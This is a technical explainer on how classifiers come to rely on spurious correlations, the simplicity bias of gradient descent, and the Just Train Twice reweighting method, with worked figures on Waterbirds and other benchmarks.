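# Using simplicity bias to find hidden subgroups and reduce reliance on spurious correlations: Just Train Twice and related reweighting methods

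## Why can a model with high average accuracy fail on some groups?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or online comments, into classes. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy on new data, which can be high even when the model consistently fails on a rare kind of input. A common cause is a spurious correlation, in which an incidental feature of the input tends to occur with the right answer in the training data. The model learns to rely on that feature and makes mistakes on inputs where the feature doesn't match the answer. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) presented Just Train Twice, a method for reducing such failures without marking the rare training inputs by hand. It belongs to a family of methods that use simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn easy features before, or instead of, harder ones.

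### Birds and backgrounds

The failure is easiest to follow in Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs, labelled each one a waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) or a landbird, and pasted it onto a new background of either water or forest. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. That gives 4,795 training images, divided like this:

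| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The four counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The table in that paper appears to swap the labels, but the arrangement above fits the shares that Liu and colleagues report, 23% waterbirds and 1.2% in the smallest group.

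A rule that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images correctly, or 95.0% of the training set. It misclassifies all 184 landbirds over water and all 56 waterbirds on land.

A real network does better than that but shows the same pattern. When Liu and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, its test accuracy was 99.3% on landbirds on land and 96.3% on waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% on landbirds over water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land. They report an average of 97.3%, which follows the convention of weighting the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the share of test images classified correctly would be about 86%.

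### What ordinary training minimises

In Waterbirds, the background is the *spurious feature*, which correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. The bird is the *core feature*, which determines the label. A *group* is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds, with two labels and two backgrounds, has four groups. A *group label* identifies the group an example belongs to. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example *bias-aligned* if a rule based on the spurious feature alone would classify it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* if that rule would get it wrong. Waterbirds has 4,555 bias-aligned training images and 240 bias-conflicting ones.

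Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on one example:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

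The right-hand side is the same quantity written by group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is their average loss. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, or about 0.012. If their average loss rises by 1, a fall of 0.016 in the average loss on landbirds on land offsets the increase.

To expose such trades, researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on whichever group the model $f$ handles worst. With $D_g$ for the test examples in group $g$:

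$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Small weights are only part of the explanation, because a large network can fit every training image, including the rare ones, and still do poorly on new images from the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained such a network on Waterbirds until it classified 100% of the training images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on test images was still 60.0%. (The 72.6% above is higher because Liu and colleagues chose their settings to favour the worst group.) The network had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land without learning enough to classify new ones reliably. Idrissi and colleagues describe this as memorisation, in which the network uses the spurious feature to classify the majority and incidental noise in each remaining example to tell it apart.

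If the group labels are available, one can change the objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or *group DRO*, minimises the loss of the worst group in place of the average:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The average loss on any mixture of the groups cannot exceed the loss on the worst group, so a low worst-group loss protects against high average loss on any test set that mixes the same groups in other proportions. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises a group's weight in proportion to the model's loss on that group, then updates the model with the loss scaled by that weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

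Group DRO makes little difference when a network fits the training set perfectly, because the loss is then almost zero in every group, which satisfies ERM's objective as well as group DRO's. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, group DRO with ordinary settings had the same worst-group accuracy as ERM, 41.1%. It needs a strong penalty on large parameters, or early stopping, to keep the network from fitting every training example. With these measures, and a search over settings for both methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% under ERM to 91.4% under group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. This trade-off is worthwhile for most purposes, and it has made group DRO the usual benchmark for methods that don't use group labels in training.

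### The other standard datasets

Four more datasets recur in this literature. They were still the usual benchmarks in late 2025, when *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used all four along with Waterbirds.

In **CelebA**, the task is to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Gender predicts the label less well than the spurious feature in Waterbirds does. Calling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time, and non-blond women are the largest group even though they nominally go against the correlation. Liu and colleagues' model classified 95.1% of non-blond women correctly, but only 47.2% of blond men.

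**MultiNLI** consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence. Only 7% of training pairs contain one, but 76% of those are contradictions. ERM does worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, where Liu and colleagues measured 67.9% accuracy. They measured 80.4% on entailments with a negation word, even though that group is the smallest.

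**CivilComments** is a dataset for predicting whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity. The commonly used version comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks. It combines each of eight identities, including female, Muslim and Black, with the two labels to make 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, so some experiments instead use four groups, based on the label and whether the comment mentions any identity.

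**Colored MNIST** is a family of artificial datasets that add colour to images of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original version, in which the model must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that classified every digit correctly would score 75%. The colour does not match the label in 10% of the images in one half of the training data, 20% in the other half, and 90% in the test data. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, well below chance. Nam and colleagues use a ten-digit version in which between 0.5% and 5% of the training images are bias-conflicting.

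The table compares the four natural or semi-natural datasets. Sagawa and colleagues measured the ERM accuracies in the first three rows, and Koh and colleagues measured those in the last.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM, average | ERM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land: 56 (1.2%) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | Blond men: 1,387 (0.9%) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
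| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Entailments with negation: 1,521 (0.7%) | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | Toxic comments that mention other religions: 520 in the test set (0.4%) | 92.2% | 56.0% |

These accuracies come from networks built in 2019 and 2020, but the gap persists in newer and larger models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that classify an image by matching it to a written description. On CelebA, models with better general accuracy tended to have better worst-group accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.68). General accuracy was a weaker guide to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car, and the rank correlation was 0.27. Three models with general accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of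 31%, 74% and 86%. When two models differed only in size, the larger one scored 4 points lower on UrbanCars on average, though it did better about as often as it did worse.

### The price of group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. These labels are easy to get on most of the benchmarks. The backgrounds in Waterbirds were chosen when the dataset was built, a word search finds the negations in MultiNLI, and CelebA's annotations already include gender.

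CivilComments is closer to what a developer would face. At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment's toxicity, and crowdworkers also had to record which identities were mentioned. According to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), the full collection holds about 2 million comments with toxicity labels, but only 22% also have identity labels. Group DRO with identity groups could not train on the other 1.5 million or so, although ERM could. Having several spurious features makes the problem harder because each one multiplies the number of groups. Two labels and eight yes-or-no identities give 512 groups, many of them nearly empty.

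Money can pay for annotation only if someone knows what to label. Nam and colleagues point out that annotators must understand a bias before they can label it, and that finding it can be a research project in itself. They give the example that to discover that image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, researchers had to synthesise pictures with the texture of one thing and the shape of another.

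Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even with only a rough idea of the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without the gender labels, giving group DRO a related attribute (whether the person wears lipstick) and four irrelevant ones such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true labels and 37.8% for ERM. But they included lipstick because they knew that gender mattered. A poor choice of groups can also make performance worse on other groups. When Koh and colleagues defined groups by toxicity and mentions of Black identity, performance improved slightly on those comments but got worse on some others, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

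Most automated searches for spurious features look for subsets of the data on which a model does badly at a given classification task. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes the case without a clear measure of performance as a remaining gap, and proposes a search that needs no classification task. So for many datasets, no one will be able to list the groups in advance.

The methods in this family train in two stages, so they can work without group labels. The first model is too simple, or trains too briefly, to learn much beyond the easiest feature. On Waterbirds it would rely mostly on the background, and the 240 images in which bird and background disagree would make up a much larger share of its mistakes than of the training set. The second model trains on the same data with those mistakes given more weight, which makes the background less predictive of the label and the bird more useful to learn.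 Nobody has to identify the rare images or know that the background is the problem. However, the method depends on the first model misclassifying those rare images. If it misclassifies blurred photographs or wrongly labeled images instead, the second model will give the extra weight to those.

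## Why do networks learn the easy feature first?

A first model can identify the bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds only if it learns the background before the bird. This order comes from gradient descent, which starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Some features lower the loss faster than others, and the network tends to learn those first. The ERM objective doesn't require this order, and a network large enough to fit every training image could use both features from the start.

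### Simple functions first

Early evidence came from Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on two-class tasks, such as separating five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs) from the other five. Throughout training they compared each network with a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Similar accuracy would not show that the two had learned the same thing, because they could be right about different images. So they measured how much of the network's success the linear classifier could account for:

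$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $F$ is the network's prediction and $L$ is the linear classifier's prediction. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ measures how much knowing $F$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and $I(F;Y\mid L)$ measures how much it does so when $L$ is already known. If $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

Early in training, the linear classifier explained nearly all of the network's performance. When the network on the CIFAR-10 task matched the linear classifier, the explained share was 0.80, whereas a random classifier with as much information about the label would have explained 0.31. The network then improved on the linear classifier, but the amount explained, $\mu_Y$, stayed level, even when the network was trained until it fitted every training image. The network had kept what it learned first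 and added to it. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that this pattern continues beyond linear functions, with training adding increasingly complex parts.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for networks with two layers of weights in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. While the weights are near their random starting values, each training step changes the network's predictions almost exactly as it would change a simple linear model's, provided the inputs are high-dimensional and overlap little with one another. The match lasts for roughly $d\log d/\eta$ steps, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. If the inputs vary to a similar degree in every direction, the linear model has time to come close to its best fit. The network needs to be only somewhat wider than $d$, a milder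 condition than many such proofs require. The condition on the inputs is harder to meet, since real photographs are far from random vectors, but Hu and colleagues also saw the effect in experiments with real data and deeper networks.

A linear function of the pixels can capture an overall colour much more easily than a shape. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A nearly linear rule based on colour would misclassify only polar bears. A rule based on shape could get those right too, but it is a more complex function.

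### Ignoring the harder feature altogether

Shah and colleagues wanted to know what a network does when an easy feature and a hard one both predict the label. For that they needed a definition of "easy", and they took the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from the feature alone. They then built datasets from features whose difficulty they could set:

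- In a *linear* feature, one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so a single threshold separates them.
- In a *k-slab* feature, the two classes alternate in $k$ separate bands along a line, so a classifier needs $k-1$ pieces.

One dataset had 50 features, one of them linear and 49 of them 5-slab. Any one of them was enough to predict every label. To find out which ones a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values across examples, which destroys its connection to the label, and checked whether the predictions got worse. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. This held for three kinds of network, and for a dataset with 249 hard features and one easy one.

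The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy. They also tested four standard image networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. All four used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

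In the experiment closest to Waterbirds, the easy, linear feature was ambiguous for a tenth of the examples, so it could predict the label with at most 95% accuracy. Every 7-slab feature still predicted the label perfectly. The networks ignored the slabs even after a search over training settings, and their test accuracy was 94–95%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the ambiguous examples. Sagawa and colleagues' network did much the same with the rare images in Waterbirds.

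Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a simplified dataset with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and random noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab feature.

All of these datasets are artificial, and a photograph doesn't come divided into features with a known number of pieces. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the reliance on semi-synthetic data to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and offer one for networks with a single hidden layer. The experiments on artificial data show that a network can ignore a useful feature, but not how often this happens with natural images.

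### Harmful and harmless biases

If networks prefer easy features, a spurious correlation should do harm only when the spurious feature is the easier of the two. Nam and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles of the two features. In Colored MNIST, they trained one network to recognise the digit when colour was spurious, and another to recognise the colour when the digit was spurious. They did the same with CIFAR-10 photographs that they had corrupted in different ways. In each case, 99% of the training examples were bias-aligned, and the test set contained every combination of the two features equally often.

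| Target | Spurious feature | Accuracy after unbiased training | Accuracy after biased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Object | Corruption | 80.0% | 22.7% |
| Corruption | Object | 99.6% | 98.3% |

The strength of the correlation can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions. Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and *benign* if it does not, and they conclude that a bias is malignant when it is easier to learn than the target. But they don't measure ease separately. They infer that colour is easier to learn than the digit from the same results that the difference in ease is supposed to explain, so we can't use the experiment to predict which biases will be malignant in a new dataset.

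Their other observation is more useful for finding rare examples. Under a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly falls almost to zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first, and starts to fall only once the bias-aligned loss is near zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. A rising loss means that the network is becoming more confident in the wrong answer, as it would if it were applying the spurious rule to the bias-conflicting examples. If it were merely slow to learn them, their loss would stay roughly flat. Nam and colleagues built their own training method on this contrast. They also note that the pattern resembles earlier findings that networks fit randomly labelled examples late in training, so a loss that stays high for a long time does not by itself show that an example is bias-conflicting.

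### How the spurious feature gets ahead

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, used Hu and colleagues' result to work out how fast a network learns each feature. They describe every input as a sum of three vectors:

$$x_i = v_c + v_s + \xi_i$$

The vector $v_c$ is the core feature of class $c$, where $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The vector $v_s$ is a spurious feature, which can occur in either class, and $\xi_i$ is random noise. The feature vectors are all orthogonal (at right angles), so learning one gives no information about another. In Waterbirds, $v_c$ would stand for "waterbird" or "landbird" and $v_s$ for "water" or "land".

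Their Theorem 4.1 gives the network's output $f_t$ after $t$ steps when its input is a single feature. Leaving out error terms that shrink as the number of dimensions grows, it is

$$f_t(v_c) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\; c\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\, \frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad f_t(v_s) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\; c\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\, \frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

The factor in front is the same for both features. It contains the learning rate $\eta$, the input dimension $d$ and a constant $\zeta$, the average slope of the network's activation function at the random start. Of the $n$ training examples, $n_c$ belong to class $c$. The spurious feature $s$ appears in $n_{c,s}$ of those and in $n_{c',s}$ examples of the other class. Its contribution is therefore proportional to its squared magnitude $\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ and to the difference between how often it occurs in the two classes,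 so a background that is equally common in both contributes nothing.

With the group sizes in Waterbirds, and waterbirds as class $+1$, the formulas give the following contributions in units of the common factor:

| Group | From the bird | From the background | Total if $\lVert v_c\rVert = \lVert v_s\rVert = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | $+0.23\lVert v_c\rVert^2$ | $+0.18\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ | +0.41 |
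| Waterbird on land | $+0.23\lVert v_c\rVert^2$ | $-0.72\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ | −0.49 |
| Landbird on land | $-0.77\lVert v_c\rVert^2$ | $-0.72\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ | −1.49 |
| Landbird on water | $-0.77\lVert v_c\rVert^2$ | $+0.18\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ | −0.59 |

The table omits the noise and a constant that shifts every image's output towards landbirds, the more common class. Even when bird and background are equally strong, the network misclassifies waterbirds on land. It still classifies landbirds on water correctly, because landbirds are so common that it learns them quickly. A search for mistakes at this point would find the 56 waterbirds on land but miss the 184 landbirds on water.

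The outputs would still distinguish both groups. Within a class, the bird contributes the same amount to every image, so any systematic difference comes from the background, and here the gap between the two backgrounds is 0.90 in both classes. Yang and colleagues generalize this in Corollary 4.2. Suppose every majority group has at least $K$ examples and every minority group at most $k$. Then, apart from noise and a constant for the class, the outputs for nearly all majority examples in class $+1$ lie above $\lVert v_s\rVert^2(K-k)/n$ in the same units, and those for nearly all minority examples below the negative of that value. In class $-1$ the signs are reversed. The groups can be distinguished if this gap is large compared with the noise, and Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, looks for it by clustering the outputs.

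Their Theorem 4.3 concerns a later moment, after about $d\log d/\eta$ steps, when the approximating linear model has converged. What matters then is how noisy each feature is. Its noise-to-signal ratio is $R = \sigma/\lVert v\rVert$, the size of the noise in the feature's direction divided by the feature's magnitude. For examples in a majority group, the contribution of the core feature is at most

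$$|f_T(v_c)| \le \frac{\sqrt2\,R_s}{R_c} + \text{small terms}$$

where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the ratios for the spurious and core features. The network is aiming for an output of $+1$ or $-1$. If the background is ten times less noisy than the bird, the bird can account for at most about 0.14 of that. If they are equally noisy, the bound is 1.41 and rules out nothing. The reason is that any weight on a noisy feature also lets noise into the output, which adds to the loss. In the majority groups bird and background always agree, so the linear model can reach a low loss by putting almost all of its weight on the cleaner one. The theorem assumes that the classes are the same size and that the minority groups are a vanishing share of the data.

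The proofs cover a two-layer network trained with a squared loss. The network's width and the number of training examples must both exceed the input dimension by some margin. Any two training inputs must also be nearly orthogonal, so most of each input has to be noise. The two theorems, though not the corollary, also assume that the linear approximation still holds for an input consisting of one isolated feature. Yang and colleagues checked this on a version of Colored MNIST. They also trained a small convolutional network, which the proofs don't cover, and found that colour almost completely determined its output on majority examples up to the second pass through the data.

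### How strong does the spurious feature have to be?

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, reduce the contest to one inequality. They call the strengths of the core and spurious features $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$, and write $\alpha$ for the share of training examples that are bias-aligned. They follow the *margin*, which is the network's output multiplied by the true label ($+1$ or $-1$), so that it is positive when the network is right. On average over random starting points the margin begins at zero, and its initial rate of change is

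$$\tfrac12\left[\beta^c + \beta^s(2\alpha-1)\right] \;\text{(bias-aligned)}, \qquad \tfrac12\left[\beta^c - \beta^s(2\alpha-1)\right] \;\text{(bias-conflicting)}$$

The core feature pushes every example towards its correct label. The spurious feature helps the bias-aligned examples and hurts the others, and its push is scaled by $2\alpha-1$, the share of aligned examples minus the share of conflicting ones. Bias-conflicting examples therefore start by moving in the wrong direction exactly when

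$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$$

When 95% of the examples are bias-aligned, as in Waterbirds, $2\alpha-1$ is 0.9, and the spurious feature has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At 75% it has to be more than twice as strong, and at 50% no strength is enough. When the classes are the same size, Yang and colleagues' formulas lead to the same condition, but with squared magnitude in place of strength. The thresholds for magnitude are therefore lower, at 1.05 times for 95% and 1.41 times for 75%.

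The condition also explains the rise in Nam and colleagues' loss curves. The usual loss for two classes is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, so a network with no preference between the classes has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Fazla and Hashemi prove that if the condition holds, then for a period at the start of training, the loss at the expected margin is below $\log 2$ for every bias-aligned example and above it for every bias-conflicting one. That would make $\log 2$ a natural threshold for separating the two groups with a first model, but the proof gives no minimum length for the period. It also assumes that the network is extremely wide, that it has separate parts for the core and spurious features, and that each feature is equally strong in every example. In a version where strengths vary, a bias-conflicting image with a faint background or an especially distinct bird can have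 a loss below $\log 2$ from the start.

Fazla and Hashemi trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and periodically showed it landbirds on land in three forms: the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The network's output for the background settled much sooner than its output for the bird.

CelebA fits the condition less well. Gender alone gives the right answer only 55% of the time, so $2\alpha-1$ is 0.10, and gender would have to be ten times as strong a feature as hair colour to meet it. Yet ordinary training still does very badly on blond men. The theory assumes that bias-aligned examples are the majority within each class, which is not true of the people without blond hair. It also has no term for how common each class is, and the rarity of blond hair probably accounts for part of the failure.

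### Learning one feature early and never learning the other

These results support two different claims. One is that the network learns the spurious feature before the core feature, and the other is that it never learns the core feature at all. Nakkiran and colleagues' networks learned a simple function first and more complex ones later, while Shah and colleagues' networks finished training without using the harder features.

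Whether a network also learns the core feature depends partly on how much the easy feature leaves unexplained. When the easy feature predicts every label, the loss can fall to nearly zero without the core feature, so there is little left to push the network towards it. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, studied a case in which the easy feature only narrows down the answer. Du joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs, with the photograph as the label, so that a 1, for example, always came with a car or a cat. When tested on new combinations, the trained network classified 99.7% of the images with a 1 as a car or a cat. Within that group, it labelled 99% of the dogs as cats. It had used the digit to reduce four labels to two, then the photograph to choose the closer one.

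However, networks do not always learn the core feature when the easy one leaves some examples unexplained. Shah and colleagues' unreliable linear feature left 5% of the examples unexplained, and the networks memorised most of them. In Waterbirds the background also leaves 5% of the images unexplained (240 images), but the outcome is between memorising them and fully learning the core feature. Liu and colleagues' network still classified most new waterbirds on land correctly, which it could not have done from the background alone. Refitting only the last layer of Du's network recovered part of its lost accuracy, so a network can also contain core features that it makes little use of.

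The first model in a two-stage method relies only on the claim that the easy feature is learned first, since its training can stop while the background still dominates. The second model has to learn the bird, and the inequality suggests why reweighting could help. If each of the 240 bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds counts about 19 times, their total weight equals that of the 4,555 bias-aligned images. The weighted value of $\alpha$ is then 0.5, which removes the background's early advantage. But the background is still in every picture, and a large network can still memorise the rare images.

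## How does Just Train Twice find and upweight the hard examples?

Just Train Twice, or JTT, is two ordinary training runs with a change to the data in between. Liu and colleagues set it out in four steps:

1. Train a first model by ERM on the whole training set for $T$ epochs, or passes through the data.
2. Run that model on the same training set. The examples it misclassifies form the *error set*, $E$.
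3. Build a second training set that contains every example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model by ERM on the new set, starting again from the beginning. This is the model for use.

Repeating the examples has the same effect as giving them more weight in the loss:

$$J(\theta, E) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

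If $\lambda$ is 1, this is the ERM objective up to a constant factor. None of the four steps uses group labels. Developers need them only for a smaller validation set, where they choose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings by the second model's worst-group accuracy. However, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that without group labels, JTT mostly did no better than ERM.

Both models start from the same pretrained network, ResNet-50 for images or BERT for text, so "starting again" means returning to the pretrained weights. This discards whatever the first model learned about backgrounds, but it may not be the best choice. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, kept JTT's upweighting but continued training the first model. This worked better than restarting in their experiments, although their first model differs from JTT's.

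### A worked example on Waterbirds

Liu and colleagues used the group labels in Waterbirds, which JTT never sees during training, to examine the error set. It included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the error set, which therefore had about 257 images. Liu and colleagues also report each group's *enrichment*, its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. Landbirds on water are 3.8% of the training set and have an enrichment of 6.97, so they make up about 26.5% of the error set, or 68 images.

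The last column of the table shows the result of step 3 with $\lambda = 100$, the value selected for Waterbirds in the search over settings. For waterbirds on land, 49 images appear 100 times each and the other 7 appear once, for a total of 4,907.

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | In the error set | Share of the group misclassified | Images after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 87.5% | 4,907 (16%) |
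| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 68 | 37% | 6,916 (23%) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 13% | 14,521 (48%) |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% | 3,894 (13%) |
| All | 4,795 | | 257 | 5% | 30,238 |

The share of images whose background matches the bird falls from 95% to 61%. In the original training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have water behind them. In the new one the figures are 75% and 64%, so the background is a weak predictor of the type of bird. Waterbirds are now the majority on both backgrounds, at 68% of images with water and 56% of those with land. A classifier that used only the background could do no better than answer "waterbird" every time, which would be right 64% of the time, so the second model has to use the bird itself to improve on that.

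Fazla and Hashemi's inequality gives a rough idea of how much upweighting helps. Before upweighting, the background had to be 1.11 times as strong a feature as the bird to push bias-conflicting images in the wrong direction at the start of training. After upweighting, with 61% of the images bias-aligned, it has to be about 4.6 times as strong.

The upweighting also changes the balance of the labels, raising waterbirds from 23% of the images to 64%. A larger $\lambda$ would not remove the remaining correlation, because as $\lambda$ grows, the mixture approaches that of the error set, in which 54% of the images are bias-aligned and 72% are waterbirds.

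### Not all of the mistakes are bias-conflicting

Only 117 of the 257 images in the error set, or 46%, are bias-conflicting. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive what this share should be if the first model simply follows the spurious feature. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples that are bias-aligned, and suppose that the model gives the spurious feature's answer except on a fraction $\epsilon$ of examples. It then misclassifies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the bias-aligned examples and $1-\epsilon$ of the bias-conflicting ones, so that

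$$P(\text{bias-conflicting} \mid \text{in } E) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For Waterbirds they take $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, which gives 72%. The error set is sensitive to stray mistakes because bias-aligned images are 19 times as common as bias-conflicting ones. If the model misclassifies only 2% of the bias-aligned images, those mistakes make up more than a quarter of the set.

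JTT's figure is lower because its first model was biased towards landbirds as well as towards backgrounds, and the error set reflects both biases. The formula assumes the same $\epsilon$ for every group, but the model's prediction differed from the class the background suggested on 3% of the bias-aligned images and 51% of the bias-conflicting ones. Most of the bias-conflicting images were landbirds on water, which the model usually classified correctly. It also misclassified 13% of waterbirds on water, even though the background matched their class. Both results fit the early-training formulas of Yang and colleagues, in which the network learns the common class faster and leans towards it.

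An independent measurement gave similar results. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran JTT's first stage with a smaller network, ResNet-18, on versions of Waterbirds with a few corrupted images added. The error set contained 95–96% of waterbirds on land, 35–39% of landbirds on water and about 5% of the two large groups.

### Choosing when to stop

The first model has to make mistakes on its training data. If it fitted every training image, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did on Waterbirds, the error set would be empty. JTT prevents this by stopping the first model's training after $T$ epochs. On Waterbirds, it also penalizes large parameters 10,000 times more strongly than is usual for this network.

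Sagawa and colleagues report training accuracies for ERM with each restriction separately, from which we can work out the error set each would have produced. They use the same strong penalty and learning rate as JTT.

| First model | Size of error set | Waterbirds on land in it | Their share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch, usual penalty | about 660 | 52 of 56 | 8% |
| JTT: strong penalty, stopped early | about 257 | 49 of 56 | 19% |
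| Strong penalty, not stopped early | about 115 | 36 of 56 | 31% |

After a very short run, the first model's mistakes include nearly all of the smallest group, along with hundreds of other examples. After a long run, they include fewer other examples but leave out a third of the group. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs, the second model's worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and lower on either side.

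No formula gives $T$ in advance, and the best value differs greatly between datasets. The search yielded 60 epochs on Waterbirds, one on CelebA and two on each of the text datasets. Much of the difference comes from dataset size, since 60 epochs on Waterbirds are about 4,500 training steps and one epoch on CelebA is about 1,270.

There is some theoretical support for the idea that a good stopping point exists. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) note that JTT depends on networks learning spurious features faster than core ones, and they prove that this happens in an artificial problem. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, which no linear function can compute, while the third value alone matches the label in most examples. A two-layer network learns the third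 value first, and exponentially fast. If bias-conflicting examples are rare enough, the network reaches a point where its accuracy is close to 100% on bias-aligned examples and close to zero on bias-conflicting ones. An error set collected at that point would contain nearly all the bias-conflicting examples and very few others.

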